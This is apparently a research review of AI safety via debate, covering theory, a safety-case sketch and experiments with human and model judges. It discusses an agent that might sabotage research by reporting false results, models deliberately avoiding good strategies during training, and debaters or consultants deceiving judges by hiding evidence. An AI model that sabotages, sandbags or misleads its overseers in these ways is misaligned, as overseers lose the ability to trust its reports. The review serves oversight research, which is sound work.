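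In the example of the hospital program with one hidden fault, Bob says that exactly one of the ten parts is false and that each has a 90% chance of being true. For the part Alice chooses, he spreads the remaining 10% over its ten subparts, giving each a 1% chance of being false, and so on down to 1 in 10,000 at the bottom. Alice could say that the last part is more likely to be true than Bob estimates. She would be right by a tiny margin 9,999 times and badly wrong once, so on average she gains nothing. The hidden fault no longer helps her, because she now has to find an error.

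But a dishonest Bob could give the same numbers for a program that works. Alice knows that all ten parts are true. Bob has rejected her whole claim, but she can only show that he is off by 10 percentage points on each part. The protocol therefore needs what Brown-Cohen and colleagues call stability. If each part has a probability of at most *ε* of being wrong, the probability that this changes the overall answer must be at most *ρ* × *ε*, for some small number *ρ*. When all ten parts have to be true, *ρ* is 10. When the claim is that most studies support a drug and two-thirds of them do, *ρ* is only 4, however many studies there are.

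If Alice has no stable way to argue for a true claim, she loses, so the method can reject correct answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this as erring on the side of safety. In code review, the stability requirement would push Alice to provide overlapping tests, so that her case doesn't depend on any one of them. The theorem assumes that Alice can answer every part she proposes, and it protects against false claims only on average over many questions. The limit on how much more computation Bob needs than Alice includes a factor of 2^(3*q*) for *q* parts, which is about a billion when *q* is 10. A July 2026 revision corrected the definition of stability because the earlier one had led to an error in the main theorem.

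*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun et al., 2026) handles the same kinds of problems with a simpler method that works for each question. Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support a claim and that a majority is enough to establish it. Bob can challenge her without knowing which papers don't support the claim. If there is really no majority, at least 17 of her 66 papers don't support it, so Bob has at least a 1 in 4 chance of exposing her by picking one at random. If she instead says that only 50 papers support it, one mistake would overturn the majority, so Bob can object that her argument is too sensitive, and she loses.

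Over *d* levels, Bob catches a false claim with a probability of at least 1/*ρ*^*d*. With *ρ* = 4 and four levels, that is 1 in 256, so about 770 repeated debates would give a 95% chance of catching it. That is far less work than checking every smallest claim, since the full tree would have about 96 million of them if every claim split into 99 parts. For the hospital program, however, *ρ* is 10, and 10^4 is 10,000, the same as the number of smallest claims, so repeated debates are no less work than checking them all. Li and colleagues prove that no method can do better, apart from a constant factor, if the honest side can only query human judgement and has no insight into how it works. Under these assumptions, if one hidden error among 10,000 would be fatal, changing the rules of the debate won't help, and Alice needs a more robust argument.

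The robustness that makes recursive debate workable also removes some of the reason for having a second debater, and a robust enough argument may not need one. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that debate needs two equally able models, one of them truthful. They give methods for a single model whose result would stay the same even if a small fraction of the human judgements behind it were wrong. The judge can then spot-check the work, and the number of human judgements needed depends mainly on how many errors the result can survive. Unlike recursive debate, these methods need the whole computation specified in advance, so they don't replace it everywhere.

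### How much the judge has to read

Because judges' time is expensive, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculated the minimum number of bits of a debate that a judge must read to decide correctly, which they call "debate query complexity". Suppose Alice writes down the result of every step in a computation of 10,000 simple steps, each of which combines two earlier values. Bob needs 14 bits to name a faulty step. The judge reads those 14 bits and three more, for Alice's result at that step and its two inputs, making 17 in total. In general, the number of bits grows with the logarithm of the problem's size, and they estimate that it is about 20 for an input of a million bits.

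This is a theoretical minimum for an ideal judge, and it assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Bob therefore always finds the faulty step, whereas an obfuscated argument can prevent a debater with limited computing power from finding it. The paper leaves open whether debates between real language models could be nearly as efficient.

### Whether debaters can learn to play well

Most of this theory shows that an honest debater has a winning strategy, without showing that training would find it. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies that gap. In its model, two debaters face a series of questions and learn only from the judge's verdicts, without seeing the correct answers or knowing exactly how the judge decides. The paper constructs problems that opposing debaters cannot learn to solve, but that cooperating debaters can after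 a fixed number of mistakes. A cooperating second debater raises counterarguments in good faith to help find the right answer.

Wrong verdicts can also cause many further mistakes. Lechner and colleagues constructed problems on which the best learner makes *d* mistakes if every verdict is right, but at least on the order of *d* × *k* mistakes if *k* verdicts are wrong. If *d* is 10, each wrong verdict can lead to roughly ten wrong answers. A learner that sees the correct answers, with a few errors among them, can usually do much better. These worst cases don't show that ordinary debate training will fail, but they do show that having an honest strategy that wins in theory isn't enough, even if no one exploits the judge.

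### What a safety case would have to assume

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outline one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by reporting false results. Debate training is supposed to make the agent honest. Besides a protocol that avoids obfuscated arguments, the case needs reliable human judgements and some guarantee that the models don't deliberately avoid good strategies during training to stop those strategies from being reinforced. Training would have to continue while the agent is in use to keep it honest. The setting must also prevent a few mistakes from causing a disaster, so in the sketch, the agent works in an offline data centre that the company regularly resets.

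Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can make a strong case of this kind yet, and they don't know how to get the guarantee about training. In a forum version of the sketch, the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) leaves the evidence for stability blank because its researchers aren't sure how to support that claim.

According to the same post, most debate experiments have used simple formats with little recursion. In a typical three-round debate between language models, the debaters don't have to split a claim into parts or show that the parts add up to the whole. They can raise new points whenever they like, and the judge decides the original question after reading everything, without having to check one last small claim. The theorems therefore don't imply that a third round will make such a judge more accurate, and only experiments can show whether it does. In the leap-year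 debate, Bob dropped his argument about 1900 and made a new one about 2000. Under the rules Irving and colleagues had in mind, he would have lost at that point, but in a free-form debate he can still win if the judge believes him.

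## Does debate help when the judge cannot see the evidence?

Judges who have not read a text usually answer questions about it more accurately after reading a debate between two debaters who have read it, at least when the debaters can show them genuine quotations. However, two experiments in 2022 found no benefit, and it is still unclear how much of the gain in later experiments comes from the arguments rather than the quotations alone. Most of this work uses QuALITY, a dataset of questions about long science-fiction stories.

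### Two experiments that found no benefit

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired 14 experienced writers to argue for either the right answer or a tempting wrong one. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with one to three short quotations from the story. A "single-turn" debate had one argument for each answer and no replies. The judges were 194 workers on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk. They had 90 seconds to look at the material and could search the whole story, but it was too long to read in that time.

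Some judges got only the story, some also got quotations, and others got both quotations and arguments with it. The published data cover 1,472 questions, and three workers judged each question in each condition. On about half the questions, those whose wrong answer had tempted both hurried and careful readers, accuracy was 68.0% with the story alone, 73.3% with quotations and 71.7% with quotations and arguments. The three conditions ranked in the same order on the other questions, so quotations helped but adding arguments didn't. In a survey afterwards, 21 of 91 workers said they had ignored the arguments, either from the start or after finding them too misleading.

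The two writers had worked independently, so neither argument pointed out the other's flaws. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested whether adding replies would help. Ten writers wrote a counter-argument to each argument, so a debate had two rounds and four speeches. The 16 judges were the half of a pilot group that had performed better. They made one judgement after the opening arguments and another after the replies, with up to five minutes with the story each time, and they could abstain. They always saw quotations, but saw arguments for only some questions.

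Judges who had read both rounds of arguments were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7% of the time, and abstained on the rest. Without arguments, judges were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5%. When the researchers changed the bonuses to reward caution, judges were right 64.7% of the time and wrong 13.3% with arguments, compared with 66.7% and 13.7% without. The arguments had no statistically significant effect under either payment rule. An experiment with 16 judges could easily miss a small effect, but careless writing doesn't seem to explain the result. In a sample the researchers checked, at least 85% of the counter-arguments clearly answered the argument they targeted, and the average quality rating was above 7 out of 10.

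### Human debaters and a judge who never sees the story

In 2023, Michael and colleagues hid the story from the judge except for the passages the debaters quoted, which averaged 3.5% of the text. Their 19 participants, mostly members of New York University's debate team, served as both debaters and judges. The experiment did not test how well judges answered without a debate, but in 91% of debates the judge's starting probability for each answer was between 45% and 55%, so an unaided judge would probably have been right little more than half the time.

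Judges who had not read the story were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. If the two formats were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap this large about 4% of the time. Even a judge who had read the story would score only an estimated 92.5%, because some questions had no clearly correct answer.

An opponent may have helped because they could quote the passage that the other side left out. Human consultants defending a wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. In 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a consultant who was hiding it.

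Debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared when GPT-4 did the arguing. Judges were right in 78% of its 87 debates and 80% of its 76 consultancies. GPT-4 was poor at choosing evidence, and 35% of the material it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for people. It was also bad at deceiving judges, who were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer and 74% of the time when it defended the right one. Judges have less need of an opposing debater if they can usually tell when a lone consultant is defending the wrong answer.

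Michael and colleagues didn't assign human debate and consultancy at random over the same period, which weakens their comparison. They started collecting debates in February 2023 but only developed the consultancy baseline in June, so the judges had more practice with debates. The difference remained only just significant after they adjusted for who was judging, and this adjustment can't remove the effect of practice, so the study on its own is encouraging but not decisive.

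### Model debaters with human and model judges

Khan, Hughes and colleagues provided stronger evidence in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). They also hid the story from judges, but their debaters were language models, mainly GPT-4-Turbo, which chose the most persuasive of its 16 drafts for each speech. Each debate had three rounds, with six speeches in total. In the main human test, 21 people made 953 judgements on 47 questions, divided among two versions of debate and two of consultancy.

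| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate | With the full story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | Not tested |
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |

Debate raised accuracy by 28 percentage points compared with no help, for both kinds of judge. The human comparison is a little rough because the 60% comes from a separate test with 24 other questions. The researchers also ran several smaller experiments with different prompts, models and word limits while refining the method, and debate beat consultancy in every one that tested both.

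With the model judge, debate's 22-point advantage over consultancy is less impressive than it looks. Michael said in his 2024 talk that this judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time. Consultants were assigned answers at random, so a judge that trusting was bound to score close to 50%. For this judge, comparing debate with no help is more informative. Human judges were less trusting, and for them the 10-point gap between debate and consultancy matched the gap that Michael and colleagues had found with human debaters.

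Kenton and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2024 with Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 as the debater, using QuALITY and two other sets of questions about hidden articles. Three of their four judge models were more accurate with debate than with consultancy or no help. The weakest judge, Gemma 7B, did no better with a debate than without one, so a judge apparently needs some minimum ability to benefit from a debate about evidence it cannot see. All these models are now several generations old.

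### Why did the results change after 2022?

The 2022 and 2023 experiments both used QuALITY questions, but they differed in at least five other ways.

| | 2022, one round | 2022, two rounds | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's access to the story | All of it, for 90 seconds | All of it, for up to 5 minutes per judgement | Quotations only |
| Debaters' speeches | 2 | 4 | About 5.4 on average |
| Questions from the judge | No | No | Yes |
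| Debaters | Freelance writers | Freelance writers | Mostly student debaters |
| Main comparison | The same quotations without arguments | The same quotations without arguments | Consultancy |

Michael and colleagues point to the first three differences. No experiment has varied them one at a time, so nobody knows how much each contributed, but later results make some explanations more likely than others.

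Access to the story is the most plausible explanation. A judge who can skim the text may learn more from it than from the arguments, and reading the arguments leaves less time to search the text. Judges in the two-round experiment were also right 81% of the time without any arguments, under the ordinary payment rule and excluding abstentions. Readers with unlimited time score about 89% on QuALITY's hard questions, so there may have been little room for improvement. Judges who can't see the story start near 50% and can learn about it only from the debaters.

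The judge's questions probably mattered little, since human judges in the 2024 experiments were equally accurate with and without them. Debate length is harder to rule out. Longer debates didn't make model judges more accurate when Khan and colleagues varied the number of rounds. But the 2023 judges could always ask for another round, so debaters could never count on a false claim going unanswered, whereas the writers in 2022 knew that nobody would answer their counter-arguments.

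Debater skill may also have mattered. GPT-4's poor performance in 2023 suggests that debate needs skilled debaters, although the freelancers in 2022 don't seem to have lacked skill.

The experiments also used different baselines, which may be just as important. In the 2022 experiment, judges who saw no arguments still got the quotations the writers had chosen, so any benefit from those quotations counted toward the baseline. The 2023 experiment had no such condition. If most of the benefit of debate comes from showing the judge the right passages, the 2022 design would have missed it, and both sets of results could be correct.

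### Why more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate

Khan and colleagues found that judges were more accurate when both debaters were more persuasive, even though more persuasive debaters might simply have been better at lying. They measured persuasiveness in a tournament among 20 debaters, built from four language models with different methods of selecting or revising drafts. GPT-4-Turbo judged the matches, and each pair argued both sides of every question so that neither benefited from being assigned the easier answer.

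The researchers then turned the results into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. If two debaters have ratings *E*₁ and *E*₂, the first should win a share of debates equal to

1 / (1 + 10^((*E*₂ − *E*₁)/400)).

A 100-point rating advantage means winning about 64% of the time. Calculating the ratings requires only the judge's verdicts, so developers could also use them on questions nobody knows the answer to.

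Next, the researchers had each debater argue against a copy of itself on 400 new questions. Debaters with higher ratings produced more accurate verdicts, because persuasiveness helped the side with the right answer more. The researchers also gave each debater separate ratings for defending right and wrong answers. The rating for right answers was higher, and the gap tended to grow as the overall rating rose. By the formula above, a debater rated 50 points higher for right answers would beat a copy defending the wrong answer 57% of the time, and one rated 200 points higher would win 76% of the time.

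In consultancy, by contrast, judges became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive, because the consultants improved most at defending wrong answers and had no opponent to correct them.

The debaters differed in more than persuasiveness, though. The underlying model was the best predictor of a debater's rating, and a better model probably also understands the story better and finds better quotations. Choosing the best of several drafts from the same model also raised both persuasiveness and accuracy. This is cleaner evidence, but the relationship was weaker when a model other than the judge chose the drafts. The models had also been trained to be honest, which may have made them worse at arguing for wrong answers.

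Human judges were less accurate after debates between weaker models than after debates between copies of GPT-4-Turbo. But two weaker debaters with ratings 139 points apart produced similar accuracy, so a rating based on what persuades language models may not apply well to people. Kenton and colleagues also found that stronger debaters helped when the article was hidden, though the effect was smaller. According to Michael, stronger debaters also helped in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, where the debaters had trained on the task.

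### How much the quotations contributed

Khan and colleagues tested the effect of the quotations directly, using GPT-4-Turbo as both debater and judge. Debaters could only argue in one version, only present quotations in another, and do both in the standard version. The judge was least accurate with arguments alone, which made lying easier. It was most accurate with quotations alone, and much less accurate in the standard version, where debaters could also explain their quotations.

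The researchers kept the explanations anyway because they are easier for people to read and closer to how people use language models. In the survey of 16 human judges, 81% said they mostly used quotations to decide. In 67% of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the debater with the right answer had chosen its quotations poorly. Often the story contained a sentence that would have settled the question, but the debater never quoted it. The more persuasive debaters also tended to use more verified quotations, and longer ones, so the ratings measured, at least in part, skill at finding evidence.

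Khan and colleagues limit their conclusions to debates where debaters can show the judge verified evidence. They expect other subjects to need other tools, such as simulators for mathematics or experimental data for physics. They also note that a strong model may know things it can't cite, which a quotation checker can't verify.

### Debating an image the judge cannot see

Adhikari and Lapata (2025), in *Debating for Better Reasoning*, replaced the hidden story with a hidden image. Their debaters were four small models that could process images and text, and their judge could process only text. They staged a debate only when two models disagreed, and each debater defended its own answer. They ran 8,659 debates across three question sets, which ranged from simple yes-or-no questions to college-level problems. Each debate had two rounds, with four speeches in total.

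Each debater wrote a detailed description of the image, and the judge checked whether the debater's arguments were consistent with it. The judge had to do this because no software could check claims about the image the way a quotation checker compares words with a text. The table gives accuracy on the questions where each model disagreed with another.

| Model | Its own answers | Judge after consultancy | Judge after debate | Debate's lead over consultancy |
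|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo-O | 30.7% | 46.5% | 59.3% | 12.8 points |
| Molmo-D | 37.7% | 51.7% | 58.7% | 7.0 points |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 45.2% | 55.3% | 58.6% | 3.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 55.0% | 59.9% | 60.5% | 0.6 points |

Debate did best in every row, but most of its advantage over consultancy came from the weaker models. Consultants here also defended their own answers, and most convinced the judge much more often than they were right. With Qwen2.5-VL, the most accurate of the four models, debate was only 0.6 points better than consultancy. Someone who already knew which model was best would have gained little from adding an opponent.

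The judge's only disadvantage was that it couldn't see the image. It was a 32-billion-parameter model built for reasoning, while each debater had about 7 billion parameters, so some of the improvement may have come from the judge's own reasoning about the descriptions. The study didn't test this by having the judge read both descriptions without the arguments. Consistency is also a weak check, because a debater that misreads the image can argue consistently from a wrong description. Adhikari and Lapata acknowledge that an eloquent model with a hallucinated description could mislead the judge.

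The judge's written reasoning also served as training data for other models. LLaVA-1.5, an older model, improved from 45.3% to 52.1% on average when trained on reasoning from debates, but fell to 43.4% when trained on reasoning from consultancies.

### Better judgement or just better access to evidence?

The main objection to the hidden-evidence experiments is that the debaters may just be finding information for the judge. When Kenton and colleagues let their judges read the hidden articles directly, every judge model did best this way, including the weakest. They concluded that information is best used directly rather than filtered through a debate. The model judge in the 2024 QuALITY experiments likewise scored 92.5% with the story and 76% with a debate about it.

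*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025), which uses the same kind of debate, claims that hiding the text forces the judge to decide solely on the quality of the arguments. That is hard to accept when debaters can quote, because the judge learns something true about the story from a verified quotation, even if the argument around it is poor. Kenton and colleagues call this way of limiting the judge artificial. They see the results as promising early evidence, but say that an information gap alone doesn't allow a full test of debate's theoretical advantages.

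One reply is that much of the help a supervisor needs is in finding the right evidence. No one can expect a reviewer to read the whole scientific literature on a question. Michael and colleagues consider it promising that their judges reached 84% accuracy after seeing so little of each story, because the same approach might work with collections of evidence far too large to read.

The amount of evidence also doesn't explain why debate beat consultancy. The human consultants in 2023 revealed 5.8% of the story on average, compared with 3.5% in debates, yet their judges were less accurate. A dishonest consultant can quote at length and still avoid the passage that would hurt their case. Debaters are still retrieving evidence, but each has a reason to look for what the other would prefer to leave out, which makes it harder to hide something important.

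Michael and colleagues also suggest that debate has a benefit besides retrieval. If a well-informed opponent can't refute a debater's claim, the judge has some reason to believe it even without a quotation. This might explain why debates needed less quoted text than consultancies, but they didn't test it separately.

In the experiments that come closest to separating arguments from evidence, arguments did not improve judgement. Adding them to quotations didn't help people in 2022, and it made a model judge less accurate in 2024. The 2024 result still depended on having two opponents, because each side chose its own quotations. That result is good evidence for letting opponents choose what the judge reads, but not for having them argue about it.

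## Does debate help when the judge can see the whole problem?

When the judge can see everything the debaters see, debate has helped some judges and made no difference to others. Judges are usually more accurate with debate than with consultancy. Debate's advantage over judging alone was small or absent in the 2024 experiments, and in the 2026 experiments it depended on which models took part. The debaters have no hidden text to quote, so any benefit has to come from what they know or how they reason.

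### Nine sets of questions and four judges

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues compared debate, consultancy and direct answering on nine sets of questions, using 128 questions from each. Three sets came with an article hidden from the judge, and in the other six the judge could see the whole problem. Five of the six were text only and covered college-level general knowledge, graduate-level science, school mathematics, formal logic and common misconceptions. The sixth had college-level questions with images. The researchers usually gave the judge two options, the right answer and a wrong one picked at random.

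Gemini Pro 1.5 played both debaters for three rounds. On the text-only questions, debate led to more accurate verdicts than consultancy with assigned answers, but whether it beat direct answering depended on the judge. Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did worse with a debate than on its own. GPT-3.5 did better with a debate, by a margin that chance would produce about 4% of the time. Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no significant difference. Gemini Pro 1.5 did worse when it judged debates between copies of itself than when it answered directly.

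Kenton and colleagues put little weight on the results from the weakest and strongest judges. They think Gemma 7B was too weak to learn much from a debate, and Pro 1.5 had no stronger model to learn from. Of the other two judges, one had a small gain and one had no clear gain. A single result significant at the 4% level among four judges is weak evidence. The image questions add little, because only Pro 1.5 could process images, so it again judged copies of itself. Debate and direct answering didn't differ significantly on those questions either.

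Stronger debaters had helped when the article was hidden from the judge, but on the text-only questions the debaters differed less in persuasiveness and judge accuracy changed little. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge who can see the problem relies less on the debaters. They also suspect that the judges had too little practice, since developers train chat models heavily on answering questions and probably very little on judging debates. Training them to judge might change the result.

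### When the debater chooses its answer

Kenton and colleagues also looked at what happens when a model argues for its own preferred answer. They reused the existing debates, treating the debater assigned the model's preferred answer as if it had chosen that answer. On the text-only questions, the model's preferred answer was right 84% of the time.

In open consultancy, judges believed the consultant about equally often whether its answer was right or wrong. In open debate, they caught far more of the wrong answers but also rejected more of the right ones. The second effect lowers accuracy more when most answers are right. A judge who always agrees with the model scores 84 out of 100. If debate helps the judge reject 8 of the 16 wrong answers, the judge can reject at most 8 of the 84 right ones before falling below that score. In the experiment, the strongest judge was about equally accurate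 with open debate and open consultancy, and the weaker judges were less accurate with debate.

A second debater adds little for someone who wants an answer now. Debate looks more useful as a training signal, because open consultancy would reward the model's mistakes almost as readily as its correct answers. But the opponent in this format must attack every answer, including the 84 that are right, which may explain part of debate's downside.

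### A critic who may agree

Elasky and colleagues removed that obligation by letting the critic agree, and asked the judge to label each solution correct or incorrect. They used two sources of problems:

- CodeContests+ is a collection of competitive programming problems with hidden tests. They used 976 of these.
- ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles. Each gives a few examples of a grid of coloured cells being transformed, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. They used 120 puzzles and counted a solution as correct only if every cell matched.

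The experiments tested five pairings of a stronger debater with a weaker judge from the same developer. The table shows how many problems each model solved alone, and how much better the judge labelled solutions after debate than after open consultancy. The main score is macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. The accuracy figures come from a forum post on the same experiments, *When does debate help a weak judge?* by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026).

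| Task | Debater | Judge | Solved alone (debater / judge) | Macro-F1 gain | Accuracy gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% / 65.2% | +14.0 points | +7.6 points |
| Grids | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% / 12.5% | +14.0 | +10.8 |
| Grids | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% / 28.8% | +15.7 | +10.9 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% / 59.0% | +1.4 | +1.3 |
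| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% / 52.0% | −0.2 | +0.6 |

Only the gains in the top three rows are statistically significant, and the large Qwen pairing's gain fell from 14 points to 7.3 with a simpler judge prompt. The top three pairings also scored 15 to 19 points of macro-F1 higher than a judge who saw only the problem and the solution, a comparison in which the 2024 debates did poorly. The bottom two pairings improved on that judge by a point or less.

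Extra computation doesn't seem to explain the gain. Elasky and colleagues ran the two Qwen pairings with two independent consultants, each defending its own program. This was not measurably better than one consultant for the larger pairing, and it was worse for the smaller one. The critic's opening speech alone produced almost all of the gain, so the later speeches added little.

### Fewer wrong answers accepted

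Most of the improvement came from judges accepting fewer wrong programs. With the large Qwen models, the judge accepted a wrong program in 16.0% of all verdicts after consultancy and 8.7% after debate. About 26% of the programs were wrong, so the judge accepted roughly six in ten of the wrong programs after consultancy and one in three after debate. The share of all verdicts that accepted a wrong program fell from 18.3% to 8.3% for Gemini and from 27.7% to 18.5% for Claude, stayed at 13.5% for gpt-oss, and rose slightly for the small Qwen models. The judge did not reject more correct programs after debate than after consultancy in any pairing.

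The grid puzzles show why a lone consultant has mixed effects. When Claude Opus 4.5 saw only a completed grid, it often failed to work out the rule, and 21.0% of its verdicts rejected a correct grid. An explanation from the consultant cut this to 2.5%. But the explanation also made wrong grids look reasonable, and the share of verdicts accepting a wrong grid rose from 16.0% to 27.7%. Adding a critic lowered that share to 18.5% without bringing back the wrong rejections.

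In one puzzle, the consultant described its grid as four copies of the input, some of them flipped, and the judge checked only cells that fitted this description. One of the puzzle's examples contradicted the description, but the judge never looked at that example. The grid had 165 wrong cells. In the debate on the same puzzle, the critic objected that the input shouldn't appear more than once, then dropped the point. The judge returned to the objection, found a single copy of the input in every example, and rejected the grid.

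### Two conditions for a useful critic

Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps when two conditions both hold. The critic must be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge is when it sees only the problem and the solution. The judge must also check the critic's claims, not just summarise them.

The next table compares the two conditions. The accuracy figures are calculated from the error counts in the paper. The last column shows how often a correct verdict involved some checking by the judge itself, such as tracing the code on an input or working out the rule for a grid.

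| Debater and judge | Judge alone | Critic | Judge after debate | Judge did its own checking (consultancy → debate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | 78.3% | 89.4% | 87.9% | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | 75.8% | 90.9% | 91.7% | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | 63.0% | 78.1% | 80.7% | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | 83.3% | 79.8% | 83.1% | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 74.9% | 76.4% | 77.6% | 67% → 53% |

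In the top three pairings, the critic was 11 to 15 points more accurate than the judge alone, and the judge's final accuracy was close to the critic's. The gpt-oss critic was less accurate than its judge, so the judge had nothing to gain by listening to it. The small Qwen critic was barely more accurate than its judge.

Debate's benefit depends on whether the critic checks solutions better than the judge does, and a strong model can check well without being much better than its judge. A simpler explanation, that any critic has an advantage because models check solutions better than they produce them, doesn't explain why some pairings didn't benefit. Elasky and colleagues found this difference in all five debater models, including those in the pairings that didn't benefit.

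In one programming problem, a critic helped the judge find an error it had otherwise missed. The task was to connect *n* points into a tree so that the sizes of all the branches added up to a given total. The total can't be less than 2*n* − 1, but the proposer's program rejected only totals below *n*. With three points, it would wrongly report a solution for a total of 3 or 4. Without the critic, the judge traced the sample inputs from the problem statement, found that they worked, and accepted the program. In the debate, according to Elasky and colleagues, the critic based its argument on the minimum total. The judge worked out the minimum for itself, then tried three points with a total of 3 and saw the program fail.

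The gpt-oss judge handled a similar objection badly. A program printed 4 for the input 0 when the right output was 1. The critic named this input but misstated what the program printed. The judge wrote a table of test results in which the program had a special case for 0 and printed 1, but the code had no such case. The judge accepted the program with 99% confidence.

Critics make mistakes too, mostly by agreeing with wrong solutions. False objections were rare on the grids, at no more than 1.7% of the critic's decisions, but ranged from 3.0% to 10.7% on code. In one case, a critic traced a correct program but skipped the line that updates a counter, and concluded that the program failed. When the proposer pointed out the missing line, the critic repeated the same trace. Elasky and colleagues think false objections are more common on code because a judge that can't run the program has trouble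 spotting a faulty trace, whereas a made-up rule for a grid has to fit several examples.

### Do judges really check?

The evidence for the second condition is weaker than it looks because no person has yet verified the labels behind the percentages. Claude Opus, a language model, read samples of the transcripts and decided whether the judge had done its own checking. A constant bias in its labels wouldn't explain the fall from 82% to 31%, but the exact figures are uncertain.

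In the forum post, Elasky and colleagues also report that the large Qwen judge's recall, a measure of how many cases it labels correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. They acknowledge that the cases a critic gets wrong are probably harder, but still conclude that much of debate's benefit probably comes from the critic's better classification, while the judge is "likely just rubber stamping". That is hard to reconcile with a judge that does its own checking 98% of the time, unless much of the checking is for show or follows the critic's lead.

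In 2024, Kenton and colleagues found that asking judges to reason step by step before deciding did not improve their accuracy and sometimes lowered it. They suspected that weak judges were replacing the debaters' good arguments with worse ones of their own. If so, checking helps only when the judge is good at it. Checking can also introduce errors, since the large Qwen judge sometimes reported a bug in a correct program that both the proposer and the critic had accepted.

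### Discarded datasets and mathematics

The choice of problems may have affected the results. In earlier experiments by the same team on BigCodeBench, a set of Python programming tasks, judges wrongly accepted solutions far more often after a debate than when they saw only the solution. Elasky and colleagues blame faults in the tests used to score the solutions. One task's instructions called for a series covering a range of dates, including both ends. A series from 1 to 10 January should therefore have ten entries, but the correct answer according to the test was nine. Both debaters wrote programs that returned ten, and the judge accepted them, so the verdict was scored as an error. An automated review flagged problems in 57% of the 1,140 tasks.

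A faulty answer key is a good reason to drop a dataset, and the team also dropped some that were too easy for the models. But researchers are more likely to look for faults in an answer key when a result disappoints them, so the remaining datasets may favour debate somewhat. The test would be stronger if the team chose the datasets before running any debates.

The paper leaves out mathematics because a final answer can be right even though nobody has checked a crucial step. In June 2026, Elasky and colleagues updated the post with macro-F1 scores on more than 700 competition-style mathematics problems for each of three pairings.

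| Debater and judge | Judge sees only the solution | After open consultancy | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |

They count the first two pairings as successes because debate beat consultancy. For gpt-oss, though, consultancy had lowered the judge's accuracy, and debate only matched a judge who read the solution without any arguments. The small Qwen judge would have been more accurate without the debate. Only the large Qwen pairing improved on both baselines, and it beat the judge who saw only the solution by about 5 points, compared with 17 on code.

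### Is this still debate?

A researcher who had worked on earlier debate experiments objected, in a comment on the post, that a critic who is free to agree isn't debating. The commenter called the set-up a "scaffolded grader", meaning a model that grades answers with some extra steps. The commenter argued that research on scalable oversight should test debates in which each side is trying to win, because a trained debater will be under pressure to win.

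Elasky and colleagues accepted that their format isn't adversarial, but chose it to make the comparison with open consultancy fair. They also described how it might work in training. If the proposer and critic disagree, the one the judge sides with would be rewarded and the other penalised. If they agree, both would be penalised if they are wrong and get no reward if they are right. They plan to train models on this game as well as on the ordinary zero-sum one.

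One opinion from a good critic can still improve a judge's labels, but the objection limits what that finding implies about debate. The critic in these experiments had no reward to pursue, and its instructions encouraged it to agree with reasonable solutions. The judge in the top three pairings was accurate largely because the critic was, and a critic trained to win might raise many more false objections.

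### How far apart can judge and debater be?

If a judge needs some skill to use a debate, debate should work less well as the judge falls further behind the debaters. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tested a range of models as debaters and judges in three-round debates on 20 questions from each of four datasets, two of which had hidden texts. They gave each model separate Elo ratings for debating and judging, and compared these with its general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes.

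Judging ratings rose with general ability on three of the four datasets. Debating ratings stayed flat, so a more capable debater was no better at getting a judge to choose the wrong answer. Engels and colleagues find this promising because it suggests a good judge could stay effective against very persuasive debaters. But, like Kenton and colleagues, they prompted their debaters rather than training them to win.

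They then used the fitted ratings to estimate how often oversight would succeed when the strongest model is 400 Elo points above the judge, a gap at which users would prefer the stronger model about 91% of the time. The estimate allows for intermediate steps, in which a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises the next. The estimated success rate was 51.7% for debate and between 9% and 14% for three other oversight games, including one about finding backdoors in code.

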